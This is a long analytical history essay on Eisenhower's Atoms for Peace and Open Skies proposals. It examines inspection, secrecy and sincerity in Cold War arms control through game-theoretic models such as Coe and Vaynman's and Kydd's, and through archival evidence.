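The conditions for a deal need some notation:

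- *T* is the total value of what the two sides are dividing. Each period is worth 1 and each side values the next period at δ times the present one, so *T* = 1/(1 − δ).
- *k* is the cost to the rival of trying to arm for one period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the leader detects an attempt. It rises as the rival becomes more open.
- *N* is what the rival could expect from a conflict once it had new weapons, and *C* is what it could expect if it stayed closed and there was no deal.
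- *A*(τ) is what the leader could expect from attacking or racing against a rival that is open enough to give a detection chance of τ.
- *P*ₗ and *P*ᵣ are what the leader and the rival would each get after the leader caught the rival cheating and punished it.

A deal with inspection must first make secret arming unattractive. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](*T* − *P*ₗ − *P*ᵣ) ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*ᵣ) − *k*

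The right side is what the rival expects to gain by cheating. On the left, *T* − *P*ₗ − *P*ᵣ is the most the leader could add to the rival's share as a reward for keeping the deal. The rival loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if the attempt fails and the leader detects it. Better monitoring makes that loss more likely.

A deal must also be safe for the rival. This is the security requirement:

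1 + δ*A*(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] ≤ *T*

The left side of the condition adds up what the leader and the rival could get by breaking the deal openly. The leader could exploit what it had learned, which is worth δ*A*(τ), while the rival could shut out the inspectors and arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already divided. If the sum is greater than *T*, no division of *T* can satisfy both, and at least one will break the deal. More openness increases *A*(τ) and so makes the condition harder to meet.

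The transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ and the security requirement sets a maximum. When the leader's own spies cannot see enough, a deal exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In the airfield example, suppose the leader must watch at least 16 of the 20 airfields to be confident of spotting a secret build-up, and would be tempted to attack if it expected fewer than 9 to survive. If it knows about 12 airfields, the expected number of survivors is 9.2, and if it knows about 13, the number falls to 8.3. The rival can therefore safely reveal no more than 12, which is fewer than the 16 the leader needs, so no level of inspection meets both requirements.

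Coe and Vaynman also show that, in their model, fear of cheating alone is not enough to prevent arms control. If openness did not weaken either side militarily, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave each side militarily no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

Secrecy also does not show that a country plans to cheat. Coe and Vaynman, in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that without a deal the rival stays closed even though the leader already knows the rival will arm. The rival does this only to avoid weakening its position in a conflict. The model therefore would not support an American official who took the Soviet refusal of inspection as proof of aggressive plans.

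Open Skies was a worse deal for the rival than those in the model. There, the rival accepts inspection as part of an agreement to limit arms and gets something in return for not arming. Eisenhower offered inspection first and left the limits for later. The Soviet Union would have gained only the chance to photograph the United States and whatever safety came from a calmer adversary. It therefore made sense for the Soviets to demand that inspection be linked to disarmament, although the Americans could not have checked any reductions made before inspection began.

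### The evidence for the model and its limits

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods. One is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. By 1996, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have helped people who wanted to kill him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials thought he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

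Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, which took years, whereas limits on aircraft and soldiers required inspection. Britain resisted inspection because it would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that Britain could accept such low stocks only as long as other countries did not know about them. The exposure effect would give the Soviet Union a similar reason to resist inspection, but Britain was also worried about an ally. If France learned how weak Britain was, it would have less faith in the British promise to defend it.

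A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count them. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when the Americans wanted inspections at any time and place. They succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

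American officials also weighed these dangers at the time. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would reveal more American secrets. It expected the United States to learn more about general conditions in the other country and the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, so exposure did not favour the United States in every field. In a secret paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman also quote, American officials judged that the main Soviet worry about inspection was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets. A lesser worry, they thought, was that inspectors would be a source of authority within the country but outside Soviet leaders' control.

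This is good evidence that the problem was real and that officials knew about it, but weaker evidence that it explains any particular refusal. Much of Coe and Vaynman's account of Soviet motives comes from public statements and American guesses because, as they acknowledge, internal Soviet discussions are hard to obtain. They say little about Open Skies itself beyond noting that Moscow called the flights spying. They also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

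Other explanations fit some of the same cases. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than its rival, so the freeze effect could explain its refusal as well as the exposure effect does. In the 1980s Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. That fits a theory about how dangerous leaders think inspection is, but it also suggests that a change of leaders or political aims can matter as much as the design of the inspections. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty caused by events such as leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be open to a deal before the details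 of verification matter.

The most important limit of Coe and Vaynman's model for Open Skies is its assumption that the leader knows how strong the rival is and is uncertain only about whether the rival is secretly arming. In 1955 the Americans did not know how strong the Soviet Union was, and they were about to overestimate its strength badly. Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspection never reveals anything that helps the country being inspected.

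### What the overflights found

Eisenhower had the Soviet Union photographed without its consent. In November 1954, eight months before Geneva, he had secretly approved building a spy plane, the U-2. It flew at about 70,000 feet, and the CIA sent it over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956. Soviet radar detected the flights, but Soviet defences could not stop them until 1 May 1960, when a missile brought down a U-2 and Soviet forces captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Eisenhower then admitted that he had known about the flights and defended them as necessary because there was no Open Skies agreement, according to the Department of State's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*.

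U-2 photographs showed that the Soviet Union was much weaker than many Americans feared. After the misleading Moscow air display of 1955, American politicians and officers had begun to warn of a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The photographs gave Eisenhower growing evidence that no such gap existed.

A "missile gap" took its place after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. In January 1960 Air Force representatives said it could have more than 800 in 1963. The U-2 flights had covered only part of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were in the rest of it. Satellite photographs settled the question.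 By September 1961 American analysts believed that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 intercontinental missiles. The photographs showed 10 in service, against 57 American ones, and a later count put the Soviet total at four.

These findings strongly support the claim that Moscow had weakness to hide, but they do not prove that it refused Open Skies for that reason. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles came too late to explain a decision made in 1955. His reaction to the first U-2 flight is better evidence of motive. He reportedly feared that learning how defenceless the Soviet Union was against air attack would push the Americans to start a war sooner. Soviet leaders may have reasoned the same way at Geneva a year earlier, when their defences were no better.

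The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, shows how exposure could reduce a weapon's value. Crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare one for launch, so American bombers could destroy it on the ground if they knew where it was. Once American satellites could find the launch sites, the Soviet Union chose not to build many R-7s and waited for missiles it could launch faster.

### Whether inspection would have made the Soviet Union safer

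Soviet leaders may well have misjudged their interests. Secrecy hid their weakness, but it also led Americans to prepare for a much larger force than the Soviet Union had. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, and Eisenhower did not refute him in public because he wanted to protect the U-2's secrecy. Under Open Skies, he could have published the inspection photographs. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that American guesses about Soviet missiles had been "way off" and that the United States had built things it did not need. If the Soviet Union had let the Americans count its bombers in 1955, it might have faced fewer American bombers in 1960.

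Secrecy also protected less than Soviet leaders had hoped. Within a year of Geneva, the Americans were photographing Soviet territory anyway, and Soviet aircraft had no right to fly over the United States in return. When the Americans learned how weak the Soviet Union was, they did not attack, which suggests that the worst Soviet fear about exposure was mistaken. But Khrushchev did lose bargaining power, because he could no longer frighten Western governments with missiles he did not have.

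But Soviet leaders could not have known that in 1955, and accurate information probably would not have slowed the American build-up much. The American stockpile grew more than sevenfold between 1955 and 1960, even though for most of that time Eisenhower had U-2 photographs showing that the Soviet threat was smaller than many people claimed. Public photographs might have restrained Congress and the Air Force more than secret ones did, but they might also have encouraged officers who thought the United States should use its lead while it lasted.

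Inspection could also have protected the Soviet Union by giving it warning of an attack. In the earlier example of a rival with 20 airfields, suppose that warning from watching the leader's bases would let the rival save the bombers at 16 airfields, compared with only 2 if no warning came. If secrecy would have saved the bombers at 12.8 airfields on average, full inspection would have to give warning at least 77 percent of the time to protect the rival as well. That figure would be lower if inspection also made the leader less likely to attack, as Eisenhower argued to Zhukov.

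Occasional aerial photographs were an unreliable source of warning, because bombers could prepare and take off between flights. The ground posts that the Soviet Union had proposed in May 1955 were better suited to giving warning, since an observer at a known airfield could report unusual activity there without mapping the rest of the country. Because they covered only known sites, the posts could not satisfy the Americans, who wanted to find the airfields they did not know about.

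## What the American government wanted from the two offers

Eisenhower's advisers expected both offers to improve the standing of the United States in allied and neutral countries, and planned the announcements accordingly. To that extent the Soviet charge of propaganda was correct. It is harder to establish whether they also wanted the Soviet Union to accept the offers.

### From Operation Candor to the atomic pool

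Atoms for Peace grew out of a plan to talk to Americans about nuclear weapons. *Armaments and American Policy*, the report Oppenheimer's panel delivered in January 1953, also argued for more candour about these weapons, as NuclearPolicy101 notes. White House staff turned this advice into Operation Candor, a proposed series of broadcasts on the nuclear danger. According to press accounts of the plan, Strauss and the CIA director, Allen Dulles, would discuss Soviet atomic strength in one programme and perhaps estimate the size of the Soviet stockpile. In another, the treasury secretary would explain who would pay for defence against a Soviet attack. Eisenhower would sum up at the end of the series.

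*Candor And Korea*, a chapter by the scholar Ira Chernus, describes the project as "a kind of psychological warfare on the home front". Eisenhower had given a widely praised speech about peace in April 1953. According to Chernus, the administration then began to fear that hopeful talk would make Americans less willing to bear the burdens of the cold war, including permanently high military spending, and it intended Candor to prevent this.

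Warnings about destruction gave Eisenhower little to propose, so the speech also needed an offer. The offer was a shared pool of atomic material, and the idea seems to have been his own. C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, led the drafting and described the idea's history in a letter to the journalist Merlo Pusey in February 1955. The Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development* summarises the letter. Jackson said that discussions about a big speech on the atomic age had begun earlier in 1953, but that the pool first appeared that August, in a memorandum from Eisenhower to Strauss. Jackson was loyal to the president and may have been generous to him, but he was also giving up credit he could have claimed. If his account is right, the part of the speech that asked something of the Soviet Union came from the president rather than from his adviser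 on psychological warfare.

The subject also went through the usual defence policy process. The State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* lists five National Security Council discussions between June and November 1953, and memoranda by Jackson, Strauss, Dulles, Bowie and the defence secretary, Charles Wilson. The list covers atomic policy and arms control in general, so it does not show how closely anyone examined the pool. Strauss's doubts about Soviet stocks suggest that the technical work had not got far by September.

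### The publicity campaign

Jackson was writing the day after the speech to the Operations Coordinating Board, which brought together the departments that carried out national security policy. By 4 February 1954 the board had a working draft of a campaign. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace*, the draft called for federal agencies to spread the message through radio, television and films, and to enlist schools, churches, trade unions, businesses and farm leaders. The planners expected Soviet opposition to continue. They also wanted people to understand that the proposal would open up new kinds of cooperation but would not immediately solve the problem of disarmament.

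The effort was still under way in late 1954. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Memorandum of Meeting* (1954) records that a working group on nuclear projects and "related information programs" held its ninth meeting on 6 December. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the US Information Agency, among others, spent part of the meeting revising a presidential statement to mark the anniversary of the speech.

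Besides listing media outlets, the February draft proposed an international school of nuclear science in the United States, larger supplies of radioisotopes for other countries, and help with uses in medicine and farming. The planners thought that tangible results would make the programme more convincing. Much of this kind of work went ahead. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow cooperation with other countries, and the government later signed agreements with 37 of them.

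Jackson believed that psychological warfare could not be separated from what a government actually does, according to an Eisenhower Library guide to its records on propaganda. An offer he designed could therefore be entirely propaganda and still be one the government intended to keep.

### How Open Skies reached Geneva

Eisenhower was wary of disarmament talks in 1955. At a National Security Council meeting in February, he compared the situation to that of Carthage, whose citizens trusted Roman promises, gave up their arms and were then attacked. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, sees this wariness as the root of Eisenhower's dilemma, since he had to avoid looking like an enemy of peace but did not want to give up the American lead. In March, Eisenhower made Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, his special assistant on disarmament. Stassen drew up an ambitious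 plan for an international commission that would halt the growth of all arms production, including nuclear weapons, and send inspectors to check.

Nelson Rockefeller worked separately. In June he brought eleven specialists to the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, for six days to find ways to exploit the communist bloc's weaknesses at the coming summit. The group, which called itself the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, suggested among other things a convention that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes. Some people in the government criticized the panel's report. Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, told a colleague that its good points were mostly "neutralized or cancelled out by unrealistic proposals".

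Rockefeller kept pressing, and sent Eisenhower a memorandum in the days before the summit. But the official policy paper for Geneva, which Eisenhower approved on 11 July, did not mention the flights. Dulles wanted the leaders to stick to generalities and leave the bargaining to their foreign ministers. Jackson noted in his log for 11 July that Dulles also feared Eisenhower, a generous man, might take a Soviet promise at face value.

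Dulles had more doubts about the summit than about photography. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955) records that on 16 July he told Eisenhower that "photographic inspection" seemed to have a great deal of promise. Three days later, in Paris, a few of the president's closest advisers decided to recommend the proposal and to hide it from the other delegations and most of the State Department, according to a secret 1983 study by State Department historians, now in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987* folder. The study adds that the Americans had resisted British and French disarmament schemes for the summit partly because they did not want anyone to pre-empt their own.

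At breakfast on 20 July, Eisenhower mentioned mutual overflights to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. He said the United States would lose nothing by them, because the Russians already knew where its installations were. At lunch he asked Marshal Zhukov, without mentioning aircraft, whether inspection of large installations, such as airfields and missile factories, would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov said it would be "entirely possible" and that he agreed in principle.

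McDonnell suspects that this was a trap and that Eisenhower wanted the Soviets to reject something they had just favoured. The evidence for that is thin. The conversation was private, so a Soviet change of mind would have embarrassed nobody in public, and Eisenhower had probably not made his final decision. Stassen, by now a supporter, gave him a draft of the remarks only that evening. It is just as likely that Eisenhower was finding out how much inspection Zhukov would accept.

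The secrecy is better evidence of a publicity motive. A government that cares mostly about agreement will usually show the other side its terms beforehand to find out which ones are unacceptable. Eisenhower's advisers kept the proposal secret to surprise the conference, and so lost a chance to learn before 21 July that leaving out the overseas bases would be a problem.

### Offers that pay either way

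The United States stood to gain from Open Skies whether or not the Soviet Union accepted. If the Soviets accepted, the Americans would get photographs, which McDonnell points out they could have used for nuclear targeting. If the Soviets refused, they would look like the obstacle to peace. Atoms for Peace was similar, since Soviet acceptance would have improved the American position in fissionable material.

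Suppose acceptance is worth *A* to the leader, refusal is worth *R*, and making no offer is worth nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *q*, the offer is worth *qA* + (1 − *q*)*R*, which is positive for every *q* when *A* and *R* are both positive. The leader should then make the offer whichever answer it expects and whichever it would prefer. The rival therefore learns almost nothing about what the leader wants from the fact that it made the offer.

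The leader reveals its preference when it can improve the terms of its offer. Suppose the original offer has a 10 percent chance of acceptance. A concession would raise the chance to 60 percent but make acceptance worth one unit less to the leader.

| | Value of acceptance | Value of refusal | Expected value, original terms | Expected value, softer terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that prefers a yes | 5 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
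| Leader that prefers a no | 2 | 5 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

Both leaders would make the original offer, but only the one that would prefer to see it accepted would soften the terms. The other would leave them unchanged or find a reason to make them harsher.

On the question of inspection, the American government behaved like the leader in the top row. Within three months of Geneva it had offered to extend the flights to other countries and to accept the Soviet idea of ground posts. The United States gave up little with these concessions and would still have gained most from the photographs, but a government hoping for a refusal had no need to make them.

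A remark attributed to Eisenhower, however, seems to suggest that he did not mean the Open Skies offer sincerely. HISTORY.com's *President Eisenhower presents his “Open Skies” plan* (2009) reports that he was "later quoted" as saying he had known the Soviets would never accept, and had thought that a refusal would make them look like the main barrier to arms control. The article gives no date, interviewer or document, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thought in July 1955. It also fits awkwardly with the fact that Zhukov had told him the day before the speech that inspection was possible, and that Bulganin's first reply briefly gave him hope. Even if the quotation is accurate, Eisenhower could have expected a refusal and still meant the offer.

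### The historians' dispute

Historians who stress psychological warfare have mostly worked from the files of the people who waged it. Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* uses declassified records of American psychological operations in some three dozen countries. It treats Atoms for Peace as one of the major campaigns and examines how both superpowers used disarmament talks to compete for world opinion. Martin Medhurst, a scholar of rhetoric, relied heavily on Jackson's memoranda and log for his study of the 1953 speech, which he read as a carefully constructed move in the cold war. The log is valuable because Jackson dictated it daily during his first year at the White House, but it shows his own part in the work most clearly.

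Chernus bases a different argument on Eisenhower's own words. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* treats the speech as an act of policy in itself, not simply as a justification of policies that officials had made elsewhere. Chernus goes further in his later book, *Apocalypse Management*, arguing that Eisenhower never aimed at a genuine rapprochement with the Soviet Union because he always assumed that the United States would face an enemy bent on destroying it. In this account, the "peace" Eisenhower wanted was a way of managing that danger indefinitely.

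Chernus bases this on how consistently Eisenhower talked about the cold war in private and in public. That consistency makes it harder to call Eisenhower a liar, because if he told his advisers much the same as he told the United Nations, he probably believed it. Chernus's criticism is instead that Eisenhower's aims were too narrow.

In 1983, State Department historians found no evidence that Eisenhower himself saw Open Skies mainly as a propaganda ploy, though they had no doubt that public opinion influenced some of his advisers. They pointed out that he often returned to versions of the idea later. They worked from the department's conference files and participants' memoirs, and did not try to examine the summit from the Soviet side. McDonnell, using the records of the Geneva conversations, agrees that Eisenhower would have stood by the offer, and cites John Lewis Gaddis, David Tal and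 Jean Edward Smith as believing he was sincere. But McDonnell also thinks that pursuing a quick propaganda win damaged whatever chance there was of a lasting agreement.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. All of them are consistent with Eisenhower intending to keep his word, and nobody disputes that his staff wanted to win over world opinion. The remaining dispute is about how much he was prepared to change the relationship with the Soviet Union. Speeches are poor evidence of that, but the Soviet proposals of May 1955 tested it.

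### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

Soviet diplomats had been moving away from "ban first" for some months. In September 1954 they stopped demanding an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons before any other step, and said they would negotiate on the basis of a British and French plan that combined nuclear disarmament with cuts in conventional forces, in stages. They wavered early in 1955, but on 10 May they presented a detailed programme to the UN disarmament subcommittee in London. It accepted the Western ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and included the ground posts that the Americans later added to Open Skies.

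This partly met Eisenhower's private objection in 1953 to disarmament that covered only atomic weapons, since the Soviet Union would now have had to give up a large part of its army as well. The programme still had serious gaps. It described political settlements as a condition for large-scale disarmament, and observers at known ports and airfields could not have found hidden bombs.

The Soviet proposal was also a bid for publicity. *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), a twelve-page pamphlet containing the full text, appeared in New York with "The end of the cold war" and "Strict international control and inspection" on its cover. The Soviet Union may well have stood to gain whether or not its offer was accepted. If so, the easiest way to find out whether the offer was serious was to start negotiating over the details.

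### The American reservation

On 25 August, Stassen invited two Soviet diplomats to the State Department to prepare for the next round of talks. He told them that the United States would treat its earlier positions in the United Nations as "reserved and inactive", neither withdrawing nor reaffirming them (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955*, 1955). The Americans made the reservation formal when the subcommittee met in New York in September, so the United States no longer held the position that the Soviet Union had mostly accepted.

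Stassen's two reasons were that his government needed to study what inspection could achieve and that technology was changing. He suggested that, in the meantime, panels of experts test inspection methods at a few sites in each country. The Soviet diplomats were interested enough to ask about the panels two or three times.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, thinks these reasons were only part of the explanation. He argues that by May 1955 the two governments nearly agreed on the essentials of a treaty, and that the talks failed because the United States did not want one. His evidence comes from declassified records of the National Security Council and the Pentagon. One of them is a memorandum that Wilson sent to Eisenhower in June 1955. Reagan administration officials refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full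 text in 1989.

He puts the argument in terms of game theory. Political scientists often describe an arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. It arms and the other side does not.
2. Neither side arms.
3. Both sides arm.
4. The other side arms and it does not.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would be better off with mutual restraint than with a race, but each fears that the other will cheat. Good inspection can solve that problem. Evangelista says that the American government in 1955 instead preferred a race to an agreement that both sides kept, a ranking that game theorists call Deadlock. No amount of inspection or trust will persuade a government with that ranking to sign.

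Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons as a cheap substitute for a larger army, so a treaty that removed them might have increased American military spending. This challenges the model of Coe and Vaynman, who assume that both sides want to save the cost of arming.

Other documents support Evangelista's picture of a reluctant government. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) records that in January 1955 Wilson told colleagues nobody should expect a disarmament agreement to work unless the causes of war had been removed. In June, a month after the Soviet programme called for an end to nuclear tests, Eisenhower approved the conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests except as part of a comprehensive agreement with safeguards.

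Still, the official reasons had merit. Eisenhower told Zhukov at their lunch that either country could hide five hundred atomic bombs and no inspector would find them, and the Soviet government conceded in its programme of 10 May that inspectors might miss secret production. A treaty to abolish nuclear weapons would have been very dangerous for a country that kept its word if the other did not. The American doubts also predated the Soviet concessions, since Eisenhower had appointed Stassen to review the whole policy in March. But officials had known for years that bombs were easy to hide, and the United States had kept proposing to eliminate them for as long as the Soviet Union refused. The timing makes it likely that some of those earlier proposals were safe to make only because nobody expected the Soviet Union to accept them.

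The American government made concessions to get inspection accepted, but backed away from disarmament when an agreement looked possible. Khrushchev was therefore describing American policy fairly accurately when he complained at the Geneva buffet that Eisenhower's plan would leave armaments as they were.

Some Americans saw how this looked. After the General Assembly voted for Open Skies that December, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, explained the result to Stassen in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*. He wrote that the Americans had won votes by linking the flights to some limited disarmament. This destroyed the Soviet argument that the Americans cared only about inspection, and brought them "definitely nearer" to what the Soviet Union had said on 10 May that it wanted. Lodge urged Stassen to drop the reservation, which he called clumsy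 and damaging in the cold war, and said the United States could "get the same results" without it. He also warned that other governments would soon ask whether the United States was for or against a ban on nuclear weapons, even as an ultimate objective, and that Stassen's latest policy paper did not seem to contain an answer.

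## How a rival judges whether an offer is sincere

In 1955, Soviet leaders had only Eisenhower's speeches, the terms of his offers and his government's record to judge whether he would keep his word. They did not have his diary or the minutes of his National Security Council, which historians can now read.

### Signals, indices and cheap talk

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a speech or a diplomatic note, and honest and dishonest governments can send the same one. An index is a statement or act that observers believe is inherently connected to what a government can do or intends to do, so it carries some evidence of its own. Eisenhower's promise to exchange photographs was a signal, while his overseas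 bomber bases were an index of what his air force could reach.

Governments can also fake an index if they know that others are watching it. In 1955, ten Bison bombers apparently circled Moscow so that Western observers would count them more than once. The observers were fooled because they took the flight as direct evidence of Soviet strength rather than as a Soviet claim about it.

Later theorists distinguished cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that a sincere and an insincere party can make equally easily. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating. An act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere party would lose more by it than a sincere one. If a rich country spends a billion dollars on an international laboratory, and would have spent it just as willingly while planning to cheat, the spending is evidence of its wealth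 but not of its sincerity.

### How far an offer should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is sincere. A sincere leader would make a public offer 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one would do so 80 percent of the time because the offer brings publicity, as it did for the United States in 1953 and 1955.

Suppose 20 of 100 leaders are sincere, and that 18 of those 20 make the offer, as do 64 of the 80 insincere leaders. Only 18 of the 82 offers are then sincere, so an offer should raise the rival's estimate of the chance that a leader is sincere from 20 percent to about 22 percent. If the leader instead takes a step that 90 percent of sincere leaders would take but only 10 percent of insincere ones would, the rival sees 18 sincere leaders and 8 insincere ones take it, and its estimate should rise to about 69 percent.

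| What the leader does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a public offer | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Makes no offer | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Takes a step that is costly for an insincere leader | 90% | 10% | 69% |

The middle row helps to explain why governments make offers that persuade nobody. Once everyone expects a peace-loving country to make offers, a country that stays silent loses more trust than it would gain by making one.

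A belief of 69 percent may still be too low for the rival to accept. If the rival gains *G* when the leader keeps its word and loses *L* when the leader does not, it should accept only if its belief is higher than *L*/(*G* + *L*). When the possible loss is twice the possible gain, that threshold is 67 percent, so the costly step raises belief just enough and the speech leaves it far too low. A rival that started at 5 percent would reach only 32 percent after the same costly step. If the deal would hurt the rival even when the leader kept its word, the rival should refuse however sincere it believes the leader to be. Khrushchev seems to have been in this position at Geneva when he called Eisenhower sincere but turned him down.

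The weakest figure in the calculation is the 80 percent, the rival's estimate of how often an insincere leader would make the offer. That estimate depends on how much the leader would lose if the rival accepted. If an insincere leader would lose enough to make the offer only 40 percent of the time, the same speech would raise the rival's belief that the leader is sincere to 36 percent. An offer that would benefit the leader if accepted, as both of Eisenhower's would have, is therefore weak evidence of sincerity even when it is sincere.

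### Kydd's model of reassurance

A sincere leader would like to find a step that an insincere one would not copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when such a step exists. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified game with two rounds:

1. Each side is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and knows only its own type. A trustworthy side prefers cooperating with a cooperative partner to exploiting it. An untrustworthy side prefers to exploit it.
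2. In the first round, both sides choose at the same moment whether to cooperate over a share *s* of what is at stake.
3. Each sees what the other did and revises its belief about the other's type.
4. In the second round, they choose again, over the rest.

Suppose that mutual cooperation over the full stakes is worth 10 to either type. Exploiting a cooperative partner is worth 6 to a trustworthy side and 14 to an untrustworthy one. Being exploited is worth −10, and if neither side cooperates, both get 0. Each side thinks there is an even chance that the other is trustworthy.

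Reassurance works if trustworthy sides cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones do not, because each side then knows before the second round whether the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy side that cooperates in the first round is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10*s* over the two rounds, an average of 5 − 5*s*. If it refuses, it can expect 3*s* from a partner that cooperated in the first round and nothing in the second. It therefore cooperates as long as *s* is no more than 62.5 percent.

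An untrustworthy side can either exploit its partner at once, which is worth 7*s* on average, or pretend to be trustworthy and exploit its partner in the second round, which is worth 7 − 7*s*. It pretends whenever *s* is below 50 percent.

The first step must therefore put between 50 and 62.5 percent of the stakes at risk. If it risks less, an untrustworthy side will cooperate for the chance to betray the other side later, when more is at stake, and if it risks more, a trustworthy side will find it too risky to take.

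Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In Kydd's example, where the first step involves 55 percent of the stakes, a trustworthy side will take it if it sees at least a 45 percent chance that its partner is trustworthy. An untrustworthy side would imitate it only if it put that chance at 57 percent or more, because it too would lose something if the deception failed, and it would give up an immediate gain by imitating.

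Scholars disagree about how often real governments can find such a step. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe two camps. Offensive realists think states must assume the worst about each other, while the other camp thinks well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that sacrifices enough to convince a rival without risking too much. The example gives some support to both. A range of steps works if each side sees an even chance that the other is trustworthy, but none works if each puts that chance below about 29 percent. With other payoffs, the cut-off could disappear. Yoder and Haynes also note that there has been little empirical work on the question, so the choice of payoffs rests mostly on judgement.

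Rewarding good behaviour also makes sincerity harder to judge. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which one state answers cooperation with cooperation. The more reliably it does so, the more reason a hostile state has to behave well for the time being, and the less others can learn about its intentions from its good behaviour. Applause from neutral countries has a similar effect because it rewards both sincere and insincere leaders for looking cooperative.

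Eisenhower expected the first contributions to the Atoms for Peace pool of nuclear material to be small, so the United States could safely take part whether or not it was sincere. Kydd's reasoning suggests that Moscow could have learned something about American intentions from the pool only if Washington had contributed enough material for the loss to matter.

### The same proposal from Reagan and Gorbachev

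The account so far assumes that the rival weighs evidence correctly, but real people may not. Psychologists have found that people rate a proposal lower when an adversary makes it, an effect called reactive devaluation.

In an early experiment in the 1980s, Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. The plan was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied its named source. When they attributed it to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent of people thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. That share was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The psychologist Lee Ross, who developed the idea of reactive devaluation with Stillinger, later wrote a chapter on it, *Reactive Devaluation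 in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), in a book on the barriers to settling conflicts.

A reasonable person could rate the plan lower on learning who wrote it, although many people see results like these as proof of prejudice. Few pedestrians can tell which missiles a 50 percent cut would leave in place, but Gorbachev's advisers could, and he had no reason to propose a plan that would hurt his own country. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli opinion, makes the general point that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is relevant evidence.

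If the percentages were one person's degree of belief, a fall from 80 to 44 would be correct for someone who thought Gorbachev about five times as likely to propose a plan that was bad for the United States as one that was not. That view is harsh but not absurd, because Soviet diplomats had spent decades proposing bans that nobody could check. A Soviet citizen would have had similar grounds for distrusting Reagan. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that his administration and the next one used the language of stability to seek limits on Soviet numerical advantages while leaving American high technology unconstrained.

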